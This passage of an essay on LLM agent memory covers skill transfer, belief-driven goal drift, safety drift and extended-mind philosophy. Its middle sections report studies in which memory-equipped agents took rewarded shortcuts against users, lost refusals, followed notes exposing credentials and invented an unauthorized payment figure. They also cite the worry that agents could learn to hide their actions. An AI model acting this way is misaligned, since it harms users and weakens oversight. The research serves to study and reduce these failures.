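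Changing only the retrieval rule can have a large effect too. The Memento-Team compared three ways of choosing skills. The system completed 50% of its tasks with keyword matching, 79% with an ordinary embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, and 80% with a router trained to predict which skill would work.

### Skills that move between models

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, compared handcrafted skills with model-generated ones. They placed the skill text directly in the context and called each model once per task, without a scaffold. This setup ruled out two problems seen in *SkillsBench*, where systems failed to find skills or wasted effort writing them.

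Under these conditions, the generated skills often did better than the handcrafted ones. On data science tasks, GPT-5.4 passed every test on 42.0% of tasks with no skill, 47.0% with a handcrafted skill and 55.0% with a generated one. But on project management tasks, it did so on 38.5% with no skill, 44.6% with a handcrafted skill and 33.8% with a generated one. The average gain over no skill was 2.8 points, and even this counts only the better skill text for each comparison. The generated skills were also meant to be broader than the handcrafted ones, so comparing the two is again a comparison of contents.

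Another design changes the model that writes the skills and keeps the model that reads them the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, had six models write skills from code repositories and long documents, and gave all the skills to MiniMax-2.5. Without skills, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the repository tasks within three attempts. When the writing models had only a simple prompt, skills by Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered this to 7.3%, while skills by GLM-5 raised it to 16.3%. Because MiniMax-2.5 read all the skills and wrote none of them, the differences must come from the texts.

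Skills can also combine the experience of several models. Belikova and colleagues had a system revise skills using records of models doing tasks, then tested them on several models. Skills based on several models' records reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on a single model's records. Weaker models' records were more useful than those of stronger models.

Skills transferred less well to a different kind of work. A skill for handling PDF files, revised on project managers' tasks, raised scores on such tasks by 11.7 points, and one revised on data scientists' tasks raised theirs by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the two skills, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The same team compared five systems that learn skills from experience, and several improved on training tasks but not on new ones. The system they list as Memento gained at most 2.0 points over handcrafted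 skills on new tasks, far less than the gains in *Memento-Skills*, though the model and baseline differed.

The idea of moving skills between agents is older than these benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues describe how Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft, attempts increasingly difficult tasks and saves successful solutions as skills in the form of code. Voyager's developers reported that AutoGPT, a different agent, also performed better with Voyager's skill library.

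These transfers count against the idea that everything a system has learned belongs to the model that wrote the notes, because another model can use the same files and gain some of the same abilities. But the files do nothing without a model to read them, and how much they help depends on the model, the scaffold and the task.

### How new beliefs can change effective goals

A memory store can contain beliefs as well as procedures. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that a system's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people want from it) can change even if its goals don't, because the beliefs it accumulates can lead it to pursue those goals in new ways.

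A simple model of choice shows how this can happen:

```
a* = argmax_a Σ_w P(w | M) · U(a, w)
```

The system chooses the action a with the highest expected value. U(a, w) is the value of action a if the world is in state w, and P(w | M) is the probability the system assigns to that state given its memory store M. Suppose a customer service system assigns a value of 1 to a satisfied customer and subtracts 0.3 for the cost of a refund. At first it assigns a probability of 0.6 that a refund will satisfy the customer and 0.5 that a good explanation will. The refund is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the explanation is worth 0.5, so the system explains. If a few highly rated refunds then lead it to save a note that refunds nearly always work, and this raises the probability for refunds to 0.95, a refund is worth 0.65 and the system starts giving refunds, although U hasn't changed.

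Herd also describes a more worrying case, in which an agent that is supposed to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some AI systems, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same values to those systems too. The new belief changes what U refers to, which the formula doesn't capture. Herd compares the agent to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

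A frozen language model probably has no separate U that stays fixed while its beliefs change. The problem is still as serious, and it is harder to monitor because nobody can check the goals separately from the beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by defining a shift as an observable change in a model's stated beliefs or its choice of actions after text has accumulated in the context. The definition covers both text meant to persuade the model and material it merely reads while doing research.

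Herd doubts that developers can easily block harmful learning, because the mechanism that lets an agent learn where to file a report also lets it learn how to hide its actions. He also thinks reflection on stored beliefs could make an agent's values more coherent, which might turn out well or badly. When he wrote, he knew of no agent with the kind of long-term memory he had in mind, and his evidence from existing models was mostly anecdotal. He suggested testing the idea with simple memory systems, and several groups have since done so.

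### Safety after memory accumulates

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where a system's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

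The weights were the same before and after, so the text in the context must have caused the change. But saved strategies were compared with no memory at all, so any long text about solving coding problems might have made refusals less likely, whether or not it came from the agent's experience. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

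In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the experiences themselves, for 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case's history, some shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models took the rewarded shortcut against the interests of users or others in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The results fit well with authorship-blindness, since the models followed records that other people had invented for them.

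But systems can also produce such records on their own. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved stably until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. The closed loop of actions, ratings and memory created this record, which the model could not have done alone.

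Researchers need better controls to tell the effect of particular memories from the effect of having any memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three conditions: no memory, neutral memory and biased memory. It measures drift as

```
Δ = r_b − r_n
```

where r_b is the rate at which biased memories make an agent's use of tools worse, and r_n is the rate with neutral ones. Subtracting r_n removes any harm that comes just from having more text in the context. All the models tested still showed drift when they read the biased memories directly, and the effect persisted when separate memory software decided what to store and retrieve.

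Some studies of self-improving agents include malicious tasks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark in which 21 combinations of agent and learning method handled a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 saved something unsafe, and 15 later caused harm in a fresh session with harmless tasks. These counts don't measure what happens in ordinary use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) sets up a control for this kind of experiment, in which harmless tasks on the same concepts replace the malicious ones and the agent updates its skills just as often.

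In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied memory without an attacker, using unusually careful controls. They first showed why counting failures over time is misleading. An email assistant working through 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, gave unsafe replies more and more often, but so did an assistant with no memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

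To avoid this problem, the researchers saved copies of the store after every 200 messages and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. The tests could not add anything to the store. Each request also went to the same model without memory, and a reply counted as a memory-induced violation only if

```
v(x, ℓ) = 1   when the reply with memory is unsafe,
              the reply without memory is safe, and
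              the unsafe content comes from a retrieved record
q(ℓ) = (1/40) Σ_x v(x, ℓ)
```

where x is a request, ℓ is the number of messages the assistant has handled, and q(ℓ) is the share of requests that led to a violation.

The experiments covered eight memory designs. On simulated records from a medical practice and a university, q(ℓ) rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search widely through old records, but often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that keeps mainly recent ones. Shuffling the messages weakened the rise for some designs but didn't remove it, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. The 40 requests came from a set chosen for causing trouble in a pilot run, so these figures are much higher than a typical user would see. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

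Designs that summarize old records tended to have more violations. In one example, two emails authorized severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The system condensed these into a note about payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff, and then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a sum no email had authorized. The error began when the system wrote its summary, before the third employee had asked anything.

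Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested coding agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. Each test started from a note the agent had written in an earlier session, describing a workflow that exposed passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept this note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work history. The agents followed the unsafe note more often as the history grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, a difference that the weights alone cannot explain. With only 20 test workflows, these rates correspond to two and six failures.

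A developer can also reduce harmful changes by revising the rule for writing to the store. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests proposed memories before saving them and tracks how much each update helps and how often it later causes unsafe or incorrect behaviour. It reports fewer harmful updates and better memory performance than other methods. The extra checks take time and computing power, and a rule strict enough to stop every harmful note would probably stop useful ones too.

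### Memory written into the weights

All of these experiments with stored text leave θ alone, but a system can also learn by changing its weights. Herd includes fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, among the kinds of memory that an agent could use. The cycle then needs an extra line:

```
θ′ = T(θ, y, o)      the training rule produces new weights
```

Developers often train an adapter instead of changing all the weights. In the most common kind, they leave a large weight matrix K as it is and add the product of two much smaller matrices:

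```
K′ = K + F·J
```

If the weight matrix K has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the adapter's matrices are F, with 8 columns, and J, with 8 rows, they add only 65,536 numbers. The original weights stay frozen, but the model behaves as if they had changed, and developers can remove the adapter.

The argument that a model gains no agency from writing its own memory depends on the weights being fixed, so it doesn't apply to a system that keeps training the model. Training can change the probabilities the model produces from the same context. Who wrote the text still has no direct effect, because the training rule uses text and scores. A developer's note and an identical one by the model would change the weights in the same way. But the model itself would have changed through its experience, a kind of change that Perrier and Bennett found missing in language-model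 agents.

Drift also happens when experience is stored in weights. Shao and colleagues tested models from a method called Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. These models became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change after the refund, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In another case, a computer-using agent that had trained itself lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and to avoid phishing websites.

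Changes to the weights are also harder to undo. A developer can delete a bad note and leave the others, but a lesson may be spread across many weights. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model additional safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Restoring an older copy of the weights or removing an adapter would work better, but would also discard everything useful the system had learned since.

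It isn't always clear from the outside whether a system's memory is in retrieved text or in its weights. In a discussion under Herd's post, one commenter argued that ChatGPT's memory probably relied on retrieved text, because it recalled a fact from an earlier session either fully or not at all, whereas learning through weights would more likely have produced vague, partial recall. Another pointed out that separate weights for every user would tie each user to particular machines and make the service less efficient.

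A single system can learn through both memory and weights. The main model in *Memento-Skills*, Gemini-3.1-Flash, is frozen, but the system's router is a neural network that the team trained for routing. If they kept training the router as new results came in, the system would learn partly through weights while the main model stayed the same. Anyone who places the agent in the model would then have to say whether "the model" includes the router, or a removable adapter that belongs to one user.

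## Does the memory store count as part of the agent? The extended-mind argument

An adapter and a text file can hold the same lesson, yet most people would call only the adapter part of the model. Philosophers have long debated whether the location of information should matter in this way, mostly in the case of people and their notebooks. The debate grew with *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. It calls a person joined to such an object a "coupled system".

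### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads. If an implant in the player's brain rotated the shape, it would seem natural to count the rotation as part of her thinking. The only relevant difference Clark and Chalmers see between the implant and the button is location, and they think excluding the button because of its location begs the question.

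They generalize this into what philosophers call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head. Chalmers recalls in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* that the principle and the Tetris case were already in a draft Clark gave him in March 1995. The 1998 paper lists its authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

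The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument about processing from a more contentious one about beliefs. In the second argument, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

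Clark and Chalmers reply that explaining Otto's action by saying he believed only that the address was in the notebook adds "one step too many". The same step would have to be added to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

They then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same. Two systems that use the same frozen model with different memory stores are a real case of this kind, since their weights are identical. Van Duijn and colleagues also compare a scaffold's added storage to a notebook like Otto's.

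Clark and Chalmers name four features that make "belief" the right word in Otto's case:

- **Constant use.** He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access.** The information is available without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

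### Failed retrieval and doubted notes

Whether an AI agent uses its memory store constantly depends a good deal on the scaffold. Claude Code loads notes at the start of every session, so the model doesn't have to request them. The agents in *Memory in the Loop* saved up to 17 items during a task but read the store only once per run and got back at most eight items, and some saved facts never reached the context. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case, a person who sometimes answers "I don't know" without checking his Filofax. The information in it counts less clearly as something he believes.

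Occasional failures matter less, because Clark and Chalmers require only that the information be easily available in most situations where it would be useful. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, and Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep. If the scaffold retrieves Friday's note nine times in ten, the note probably qualifies. If the retrieval rule never picks a note, the note can't guide any action, so by their standard the system doesn't believe its contents, even though the file is still on the disk. A developer could therefore change what the system believes by rewriting the retrieval rule, without changing any notes.

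*Memory in the Loop* treats easy access as a matter of speed. Suppose that memory may take up at most a share β of the total running time, that each reasoning step takes r seconds, and that each lookup takes c seconds. The agent can then afford

```
f_max = β / (1 − β) · r / c
```

lookups per step. With β = 0.1 and steps of one second, an agent whose store and search software run inside its own process can afford about 953. With both reached over a network, it can afford only 0.36, or roughly one lookup every three steps. In an experiment that gave agents a fixed time budget for memory in each turn, the number of needless repeated actions rose from 0.0 out of 12 with the fast store to 7.2 with one that took 110 milliseconds to answer.

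Speed matters in that experiment because of the time budget. A frozen model computes nothing while it waits for a note, and its output probabilities are the same whether the note took a microsecond or a minute to arrive. Clark and Chalmers also put less weight on speed. They imagine a woman, Lucy, whose biological memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain, and say that she still believes what she can recall. *Memory in the Loop* applies its speed test only to working memory, which serves the step in progress, and classifies Otto's notebook as long-term memory.

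Automatic endorsement is harder to apply to a model, because it is unclear whether a model accepts anything in the way Otto does. We can at least ask whether a note changes behaviour without the system checking it first. Friday's note meets this condition if the model goes straight to the parsing function on Monday. But the model might instead output that its notes mention a conflict with the payments module, then run a test to see whether the conflict still exists. Explaining this requires the extra step that seemed pointless for Otto, because the system is acting on a belief about what its notes contain. The same explanation fits the island assistant that tried again to place the rock despite its own note that this was impossible.

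Safety advice tends to weaken an agent's automatic trust in its memories. When Shao and colleagues told a coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, it refused more of the harmful requests. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, that instruction also made the memories less a part of the agent. Developers who want safe agents therefore have some reason to build memory stores that are less like Otto's notebook.

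### Does it matter how the note got there?

Of the four features, only past endorsement concerns how an entry got into the notebook. Clark and Chalmers call it arguable whether belief requires this feature, because a person might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In a footnote they suggest either removing history from the conditions altogether or letting it count for something while giving present features most of the weight.

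If we keep the condition and read it literally, it excludes every note unless the system is conscious. A weaker reading requires only that the system accepted the information on some evidence and saved it for that reason. Friday's note meets this requirement, because the system saved it in response to the crash. The same words typed by the developer don't, at least until the system has tested them, and neither does a note planted by an attacker. On this reading, whether a note is one of the system's own beliefs depends partly on its history, even though that history doesn't affect the model's output probabilities.

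Endorsing a note is still different from writing it. If Otto's wife wrote the address for him, it would count as endorsed once he had read it and agreed. The email assistant wrote its false note about severance pay itself, but that note arguably wouldn't count as endorsed, because the assistant never checked whether the general claim was true.

If we drop the condition, a planted note becomes the system's belief once it has the other three features. An attacker who edits the store then changes what the agent believes, whereas if we keep the condition, the attacker has only given it false information. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

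Dropping the condition also means the coupled-system view no longer depends on who wrote the entries. The store counts because of what it does now, so a defender of that view can fully accept authorship-blindness. Otto is blind in much the same way. If someone copied his handwriting and changed the entry to 51st Street, he would walk there just as confidently. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would believe a tampered entry, but they don't conclude from his vulnerability that his mind must be entirely in his head.

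Suppose a company gives a second coding assistant a copy of the first one's store. The two assistants behave alike from then on, but if we keep the endorsement condition, only the first believes that payments needs the old date library, because the second never endorsed anything. This is awkward for someone who ascribes beliefs to predict behaviour, though it may suit someone who wants to know where a mistake came from.

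Past endorsement also gives little protection against error. In Katherine Power's short story *The Notebook* (2006), Otto has moved his notes to a laptop, and Inga points out that he can choose what to leave out. She then hints that he already did this after their last meeting, which he has forgotten. Otto is responsible for all the gaps in the record, but he can't see them. Power accepts that minds can extend into objects, but she uses the story to show how such records differ from ordinary memory. They don't fade, consulting them doesn't change them, and their owner can edit them at will.

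### Connected to the mind or part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two philosophers who reject the extended mind, accuse its defenders of confusing coupling with constitution. As *Memory in the Loop* puts their point, no measurement of how fast, reliable or tight a connection is can show that something is part of a cognitive process and not just an input to it. Clark and Chalmers note that a coupled system becomes less competent if we remove the external part, just as it would if we removed part of the brain. In the coding example, the assistant would also do much worse without the build server's error messages, which shape what it does next, but few people would call the server part of the assistant.

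Adams and Aizawa also propose that thinking must, roughly, involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. The writing in Otto's notebook fails this test because it refers to 53rd Street only by the conventions of written English, and a text file fails for the same reason. But the test gives little support to the view that the agent is the model, since philosophers also dispute whether the internal states of a model trained on human text have any meaning of their own.

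Adams and Aizawa had mocked the idea that a pencil could think because it was coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied that a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that it is outside the mind. He held that a part counts because of what it contributes to a larger system that does think. He also argued that some parts of a thought can have conventional meaning, as when someone works through a problem by imagining a Venn diagram.

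Richard Menary, who edited *The Extended Mind* (2010), a collection of responses to Clark and Chalmers, objects to the picture behind the charge, in which there is already a complete thinker and the question is whether an object attached to that thinker has become part of the mind. Menary instead asks how internal and external processes combine to do something, such as long multiplication on paper. The question about Friday's note is then what the model, store and scaffold do together, which is easier to investigate than whether a file has become mental.

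*Memory in the Loop* largely concedes the point to Adams and Aizawa. It claims only that a fast store, consulted at every step, has the same function as the context window, which engineers already call the agent's working memory. Someone who doesn't think function settles the agent's boundary can accept all the measurements and still deny that the store is part of the agent.

Robert Rupert, another critic and a contributor to Menary's collection, proposes that the mind stays in the head but relies heavily on its surroundings. On this view, Otto uses his notebook, but it isn't part of his mind. Rupert argues that this explains the same behaviour with less change to existing psychology. He also notes that notebooks work differently from human memory. For example, people tend to remember information better if they produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. Notebooks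 don't show this effect, and neither does a retrieval rule that ranks records only by their similarity to the request.

Clark thinks this is too strict. If an alien's memory showed no generation effect, we would hardly conclude that the alien couldn't remember anything. Clark and Chalmers had already said they were recommending a broader concept of belief, which groups cases by their role in explaining action.

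Applied to AI agents, Rupert's alternative is that the model uses the store. This view has a clear advantage because the model is a stable object that researchers can move between scaffolds and study on its own. Clark and Chalmers agree that a similar idea, the "Naked Mind" that a person carries into every situation, is worth studying. But the weights were the same on Friday and Monday, so they can't explain why the assistant behaved differently. Rupert's supporters would say that the same model received a new input, and Clark's would say that the system had learned something. Both descriptions predict the same edit, so the edit isn't evidence for one over the other.

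Clark rejects the idea that a person's mind must be wherever the final choice happens. He argues that this rule would also exclude from the mind any brain region that only supplies information to the region that chooses. A similar reply could be made to the view that the model is the agent because it makes the decisions. In many AI agents, the model's choice isn't final anyway, because scaffold code can block an action that the model proposes.

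The remaining worry is that too many things would count as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers think that the internet would usually fail several of their conditions, but that some files on a person's computer might meet them. They even allow that a waiter who knows a regular customer's tastes could hold some of that customer's beliefs.

The instruction file that people write for Claude Code is an awkward case. It enters the context along with the model's own notes, and the model usually follows it, so it has the first three features at least as clearly as those notes do. If past endorsement is not required, the company's house rules in the file would count among the agent's own beliefs. Requiring it would exclude most of them, but would make belief depend on history. Clark and Chalmers accept that borderline cases may have no definite answer, and deny that this makes the central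 cases unclear. Otto and Inga provide two central cases for people, but it is much less obvious what the central case would be for a language model.

### What remains when the notebook is gone

Otto already wants to see the exhibition when he opens his notebook. He can walk, read and decide to look something up. If he lost the notebook, he would still be an agent, though a less capable one.

The coding assistant is different because without the store and the scaffold, only the frozen model is left. The model can't run the build, register the crash or change what it does on Monday, so by itself it doesn't meet the definition of an agent. The extended-mind argument may therefore not apply, since it needs an existing agent whose mind the store could extend.

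The parity principle has the same difficulty, because it compares an external process with one in the head, and a language model has no head. The weights are the nearest substitute. If training had stored Friday's lesson in the weights, many people would say that the system had learned it. Parity then implies that the system has also learned the lesson if a file does the same job. But this shows only that the file and the weights should be treated alike. If a model with the lesson in its weights wouldn't be an agent, moving the lesson to a file doesn't create one.

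One possible reply is that the model already has some agency. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training leads models to treat the Assistant's words as something like their own actions. If they are right, the model is in roughly Otto's position and its notes could extend it. The agent would then start with the model, as the model view holds, but would also include the notes. However, the entropy results behind this suggestion also have a simpler explanation, so they give the reply only weak support.

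Another way out is to give up extension and say that a whole can be an agent even if none of its parts is. The model, the store and the scaffold could together make up an agent, just as neurons make up a person. Menary's account fits this well, because it doesn't begin with a complete thinker. Clark and Chalmers also describe the coupled system as "a cognitive system in its own right", although they don't need to in Otto's case, since he is already an agent.

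In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend a view of this kind about chatbots. They argue that a model without a mind can realize a character that has one. They compare this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although no cell moves. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Keeling and Street hold that mental states are real if ascribing them predicts behaviour more efficiently than a full description of the underlying machinery.

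The test doesn't count every character as a mind. In one of their examples, two friends play Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard. Ascribing desires to the queen helps to predict the game, but the players' own desires predict it equally well and also explain what happens when someone drops out of character, so there is no need to add two more minds. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in *Cast Away*, doesn't have a mind either, because physics fully explains what a ball does.

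Keeling and Street find no mind behind a chatbot's character that corresponds to the human players. They cite early evidence that post-trained models act much like base models outside conversations. That evidence may be less clear-cut than it seems, because G. and Lindsey found that OLMo-3 responded differently to its own text even when no roles were marked.

The same test gives some support to treating the coding assistant as a single system. We can predict Monday's edit, and probably Tuesday's, by saying that the assistant has learned to leave the date library alone, which takes far less computation than working through billions of weights. But "it follows the instructions in the file" is just as short. Keeling and Street admit that simple personas, such as a model told to be a pirate, may need no psychological explanation, and the same could be true of an assistant that only follows its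 notes. They also leave open whether Dennett's approach to mental states is correct.

The comparison with neurons shows only that an agent can be made of parts that aren't agents. A model and a file it never opens also form a whole, but nobody would call that whole an agent. Those who say the coupled system is an agent therefore need to explain separately what it takes for a whole to act.

### A mind that extends and an agent that extends

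Near the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers move from Otto's beliefs to Otto himself, whom they describe as an extended system. They argue that most of a person's beliefs are not conscious at any given moment, and that excluding them all from the self would reduce it to a bundle of passing states. They conclude that agents themselves are "spread into the world".

That is a further step, and one can reasonably decline to take it. The notebook could hold part of what Otto believes without doing any of his wanting or choosing. Each of the four features concerns information, and Clark and Chalmers mention an extended desire only in passing, when discussing the waiter. In a later statement of the thesis, quoted by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, Clark says that "actions and loops through nonbiological structure" sometimes count as parts of cognitive processes, which leaves open whether they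 are also parts of the agent.

For AI systems, whether the store counts as part of the agent depends largely on what it contains. The note about the payments module is a belief, or something like one. Suppose the store also contains a plan to move the whole program to a new database, with three of seven steps complete. On Monday a fresh session reads the plan and starts on the fourth step. Between sessions, the goal existed only in the file, since the weights contain nothing about this project. If the developer switched to another capable model over the weekend, the new model could continue the same plan. Because the store preserves a goal as well as a belief, it is more plausible that the agent itself, and not only its memory, extends beyond the model.

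A skill saved as a program takes over even more of the work, but a tool can take over work without being part of the agent, as a dishwasher does. A stored program supports the case for extended agency only if it serves a goal that the whole system pursues and revises in response to results. Conversely, scaffold code that blocks dangerous edits affects what the system does without storing any memories. A part of the system can therefore contribute to memory without contributing much to agency, or the reverse.

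### Threads and the persisting interlocutor

Chalmers has since asked what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarizes the options. It could be the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model spread over several machines, or a thread, which is a sequence of such hardware instances. Chalmers prefers something close to the last option. In the abstract for a May 2026 lecture, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Bay Area Science, 2026), he describes what we talk to as virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He calls them "at least quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires.

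Chalmers also draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series about employees whose memories of work are kept separate from their memories of home. One body has two streams of memory, and each seems to belong to a different person. A model that serves a million conversations would be a much more extreme case. The thread view also gives a simple answer to Perrier and Bennett's puzzle about two assistants with the same model and different stores, because if memory ties an entity together, the assistants are two entities.

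Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that no companion persists through a conversation with a chatbot. Each step is a separate processing event, and a company may handle ten replies in ten different data centres. Many models also contain sub-networks, called experts, and activate only some of them for each input. Birch thinks only a textual record continues, and that this isn't enough for a companion to persist. He compares it to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes help the next doctor, but they don't make her the same person as the last one.

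The data centres are the weakest part of this objection. Copies of the same frozen model respond alike to the same context, so moving a conversation from Vancouver to Virginia doesn't change how it is likely to continue. The experts don't change this either, because they are parts of one network and, in standard designs, the model selects them separately for each token. Birch adds that the model's internal state at one step leaves its state at the next largely undetermined. That is true until the system draws the next token, after which the weights and the context fix the new state wherever the computation happens.

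Keeling and Street reply similarly that if the second doctor were an exact functional copy of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the first doctor's psychology would plausibly have continued. They add that continuity depends on a character's earlier mental states influencing later ones in the right way. For example, a character that a user has scolded for being condescending may be quicker to apologize later. The hardware and even the model can change, because the character belongs to the conversation rather than to whatever is running it.

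Their account needs some adjustment to fit an AI agent with a memory store. They locate the character in the exchange between a user and a model, or between two models. The island assistants had no user to set them a task, so the simulated world would have to fill much of the user's role.

Birch's doubts also have more force between sessions than within one. During a conversation, the model can reread everything said so far. On Monday, the coding assistant has only a sentence or two from Friday's session, and the rest has no effect. Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity both sides draw on, held that a person can persist through overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other psychological links. The note supplies only one link, which is very little continuity. But the same frozen model reads the note on Monday, so the assistant is less like a change of doctors than like one doctor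 who forgets every appointment and depends on her notes. This is very nearly Otto's situation, except that Otto's body and desires last through the night.

A store can also branch, which an ordinary conversation rarely does. If four sessions start from the same notes on Monday morning, each has an equal claim to continue Friday's thread. They can't all be identical to it, because they are distinct from one another. If the company replaces the model but keeps the store, the old agent is gone on the model view, whereas on Keeling and Street's view the character could continue as long as the new model could carry on in much the same way. Some saved skills have worked well with other models and some have made them perform worse, so anyone claiming this kind of continuity would have to test it for each change of model.

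## Tests for where an agent begins and ends

With a precise definition of agency, we could hold the model and the coupled system to the same standard. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a definition that the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, and divide it into four conditions:

- **Boundary.** Something separates the system from its surroundings.
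- **Source of action.** The system's actions start inside it, as when a bird flaps its wings. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't meet this condition.
- **Goal.** The system has goals or norms that guide its dealings with its surroundings.
- **Adaptation.** The system steers what happens to it in light of those goals.

A system that fails any of the four isn't an agent.

### Applying the four conditions

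We can draw the boundary around the model or around the coupled system, and the choice changes how the other conditions apply. If we draw it around the model, Friday's note is outside, and on Monday the note and the request together lead the model to the parsing function. Drawing it around the coupled system puts the note inside, so Monday's edit is partly caused by something the system did on Friday. The developer's request prompts the edit in both cases, but an employee who acts on a request is still the source of her actions.

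The goal condition separates the model from the coupled system less clearly. The developer supplies the goal of getting the build to pass, and both the model's outputs and the coupled system's actions tend towards it. The main difference is that the coupled system can keep a goal between sessions.

Barandiaran himself sets a higher standard in *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which applies the original 2009 conditions to language models. Under these conditions, a system must produce or at least sustain itself, and its norms must come from its own need to keep going. The paper's standard example of an agent is a bacterium. Its metabolism builds its parts and membrane, which makes some chemicals good for it and others bad, and it swims towards sugar. By contrast, a language model depends on people to build and maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and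 it responds passively to prompts.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to recover some of his lost agency. They accept that memory, planning and tools make a model more of a source of its own interactions, but deny that the result is an agent, because it doesn't sustain itself or generate its own norms.

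Their objection that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity applies only to the model, since a system that rewrites its memory plainly is affected. But the coupled system doesn't repair its own servers either, and nothing is at stake for it if the build fails. By this standard neither the model nor the system is an agent, so anyone who wants to argue that one of them is needs a weaker standard.

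### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices for profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

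Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

```
p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
```

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. When experimenters change q to 0.1, the two figures trade places, and a mouse that has found out about the change will go left.

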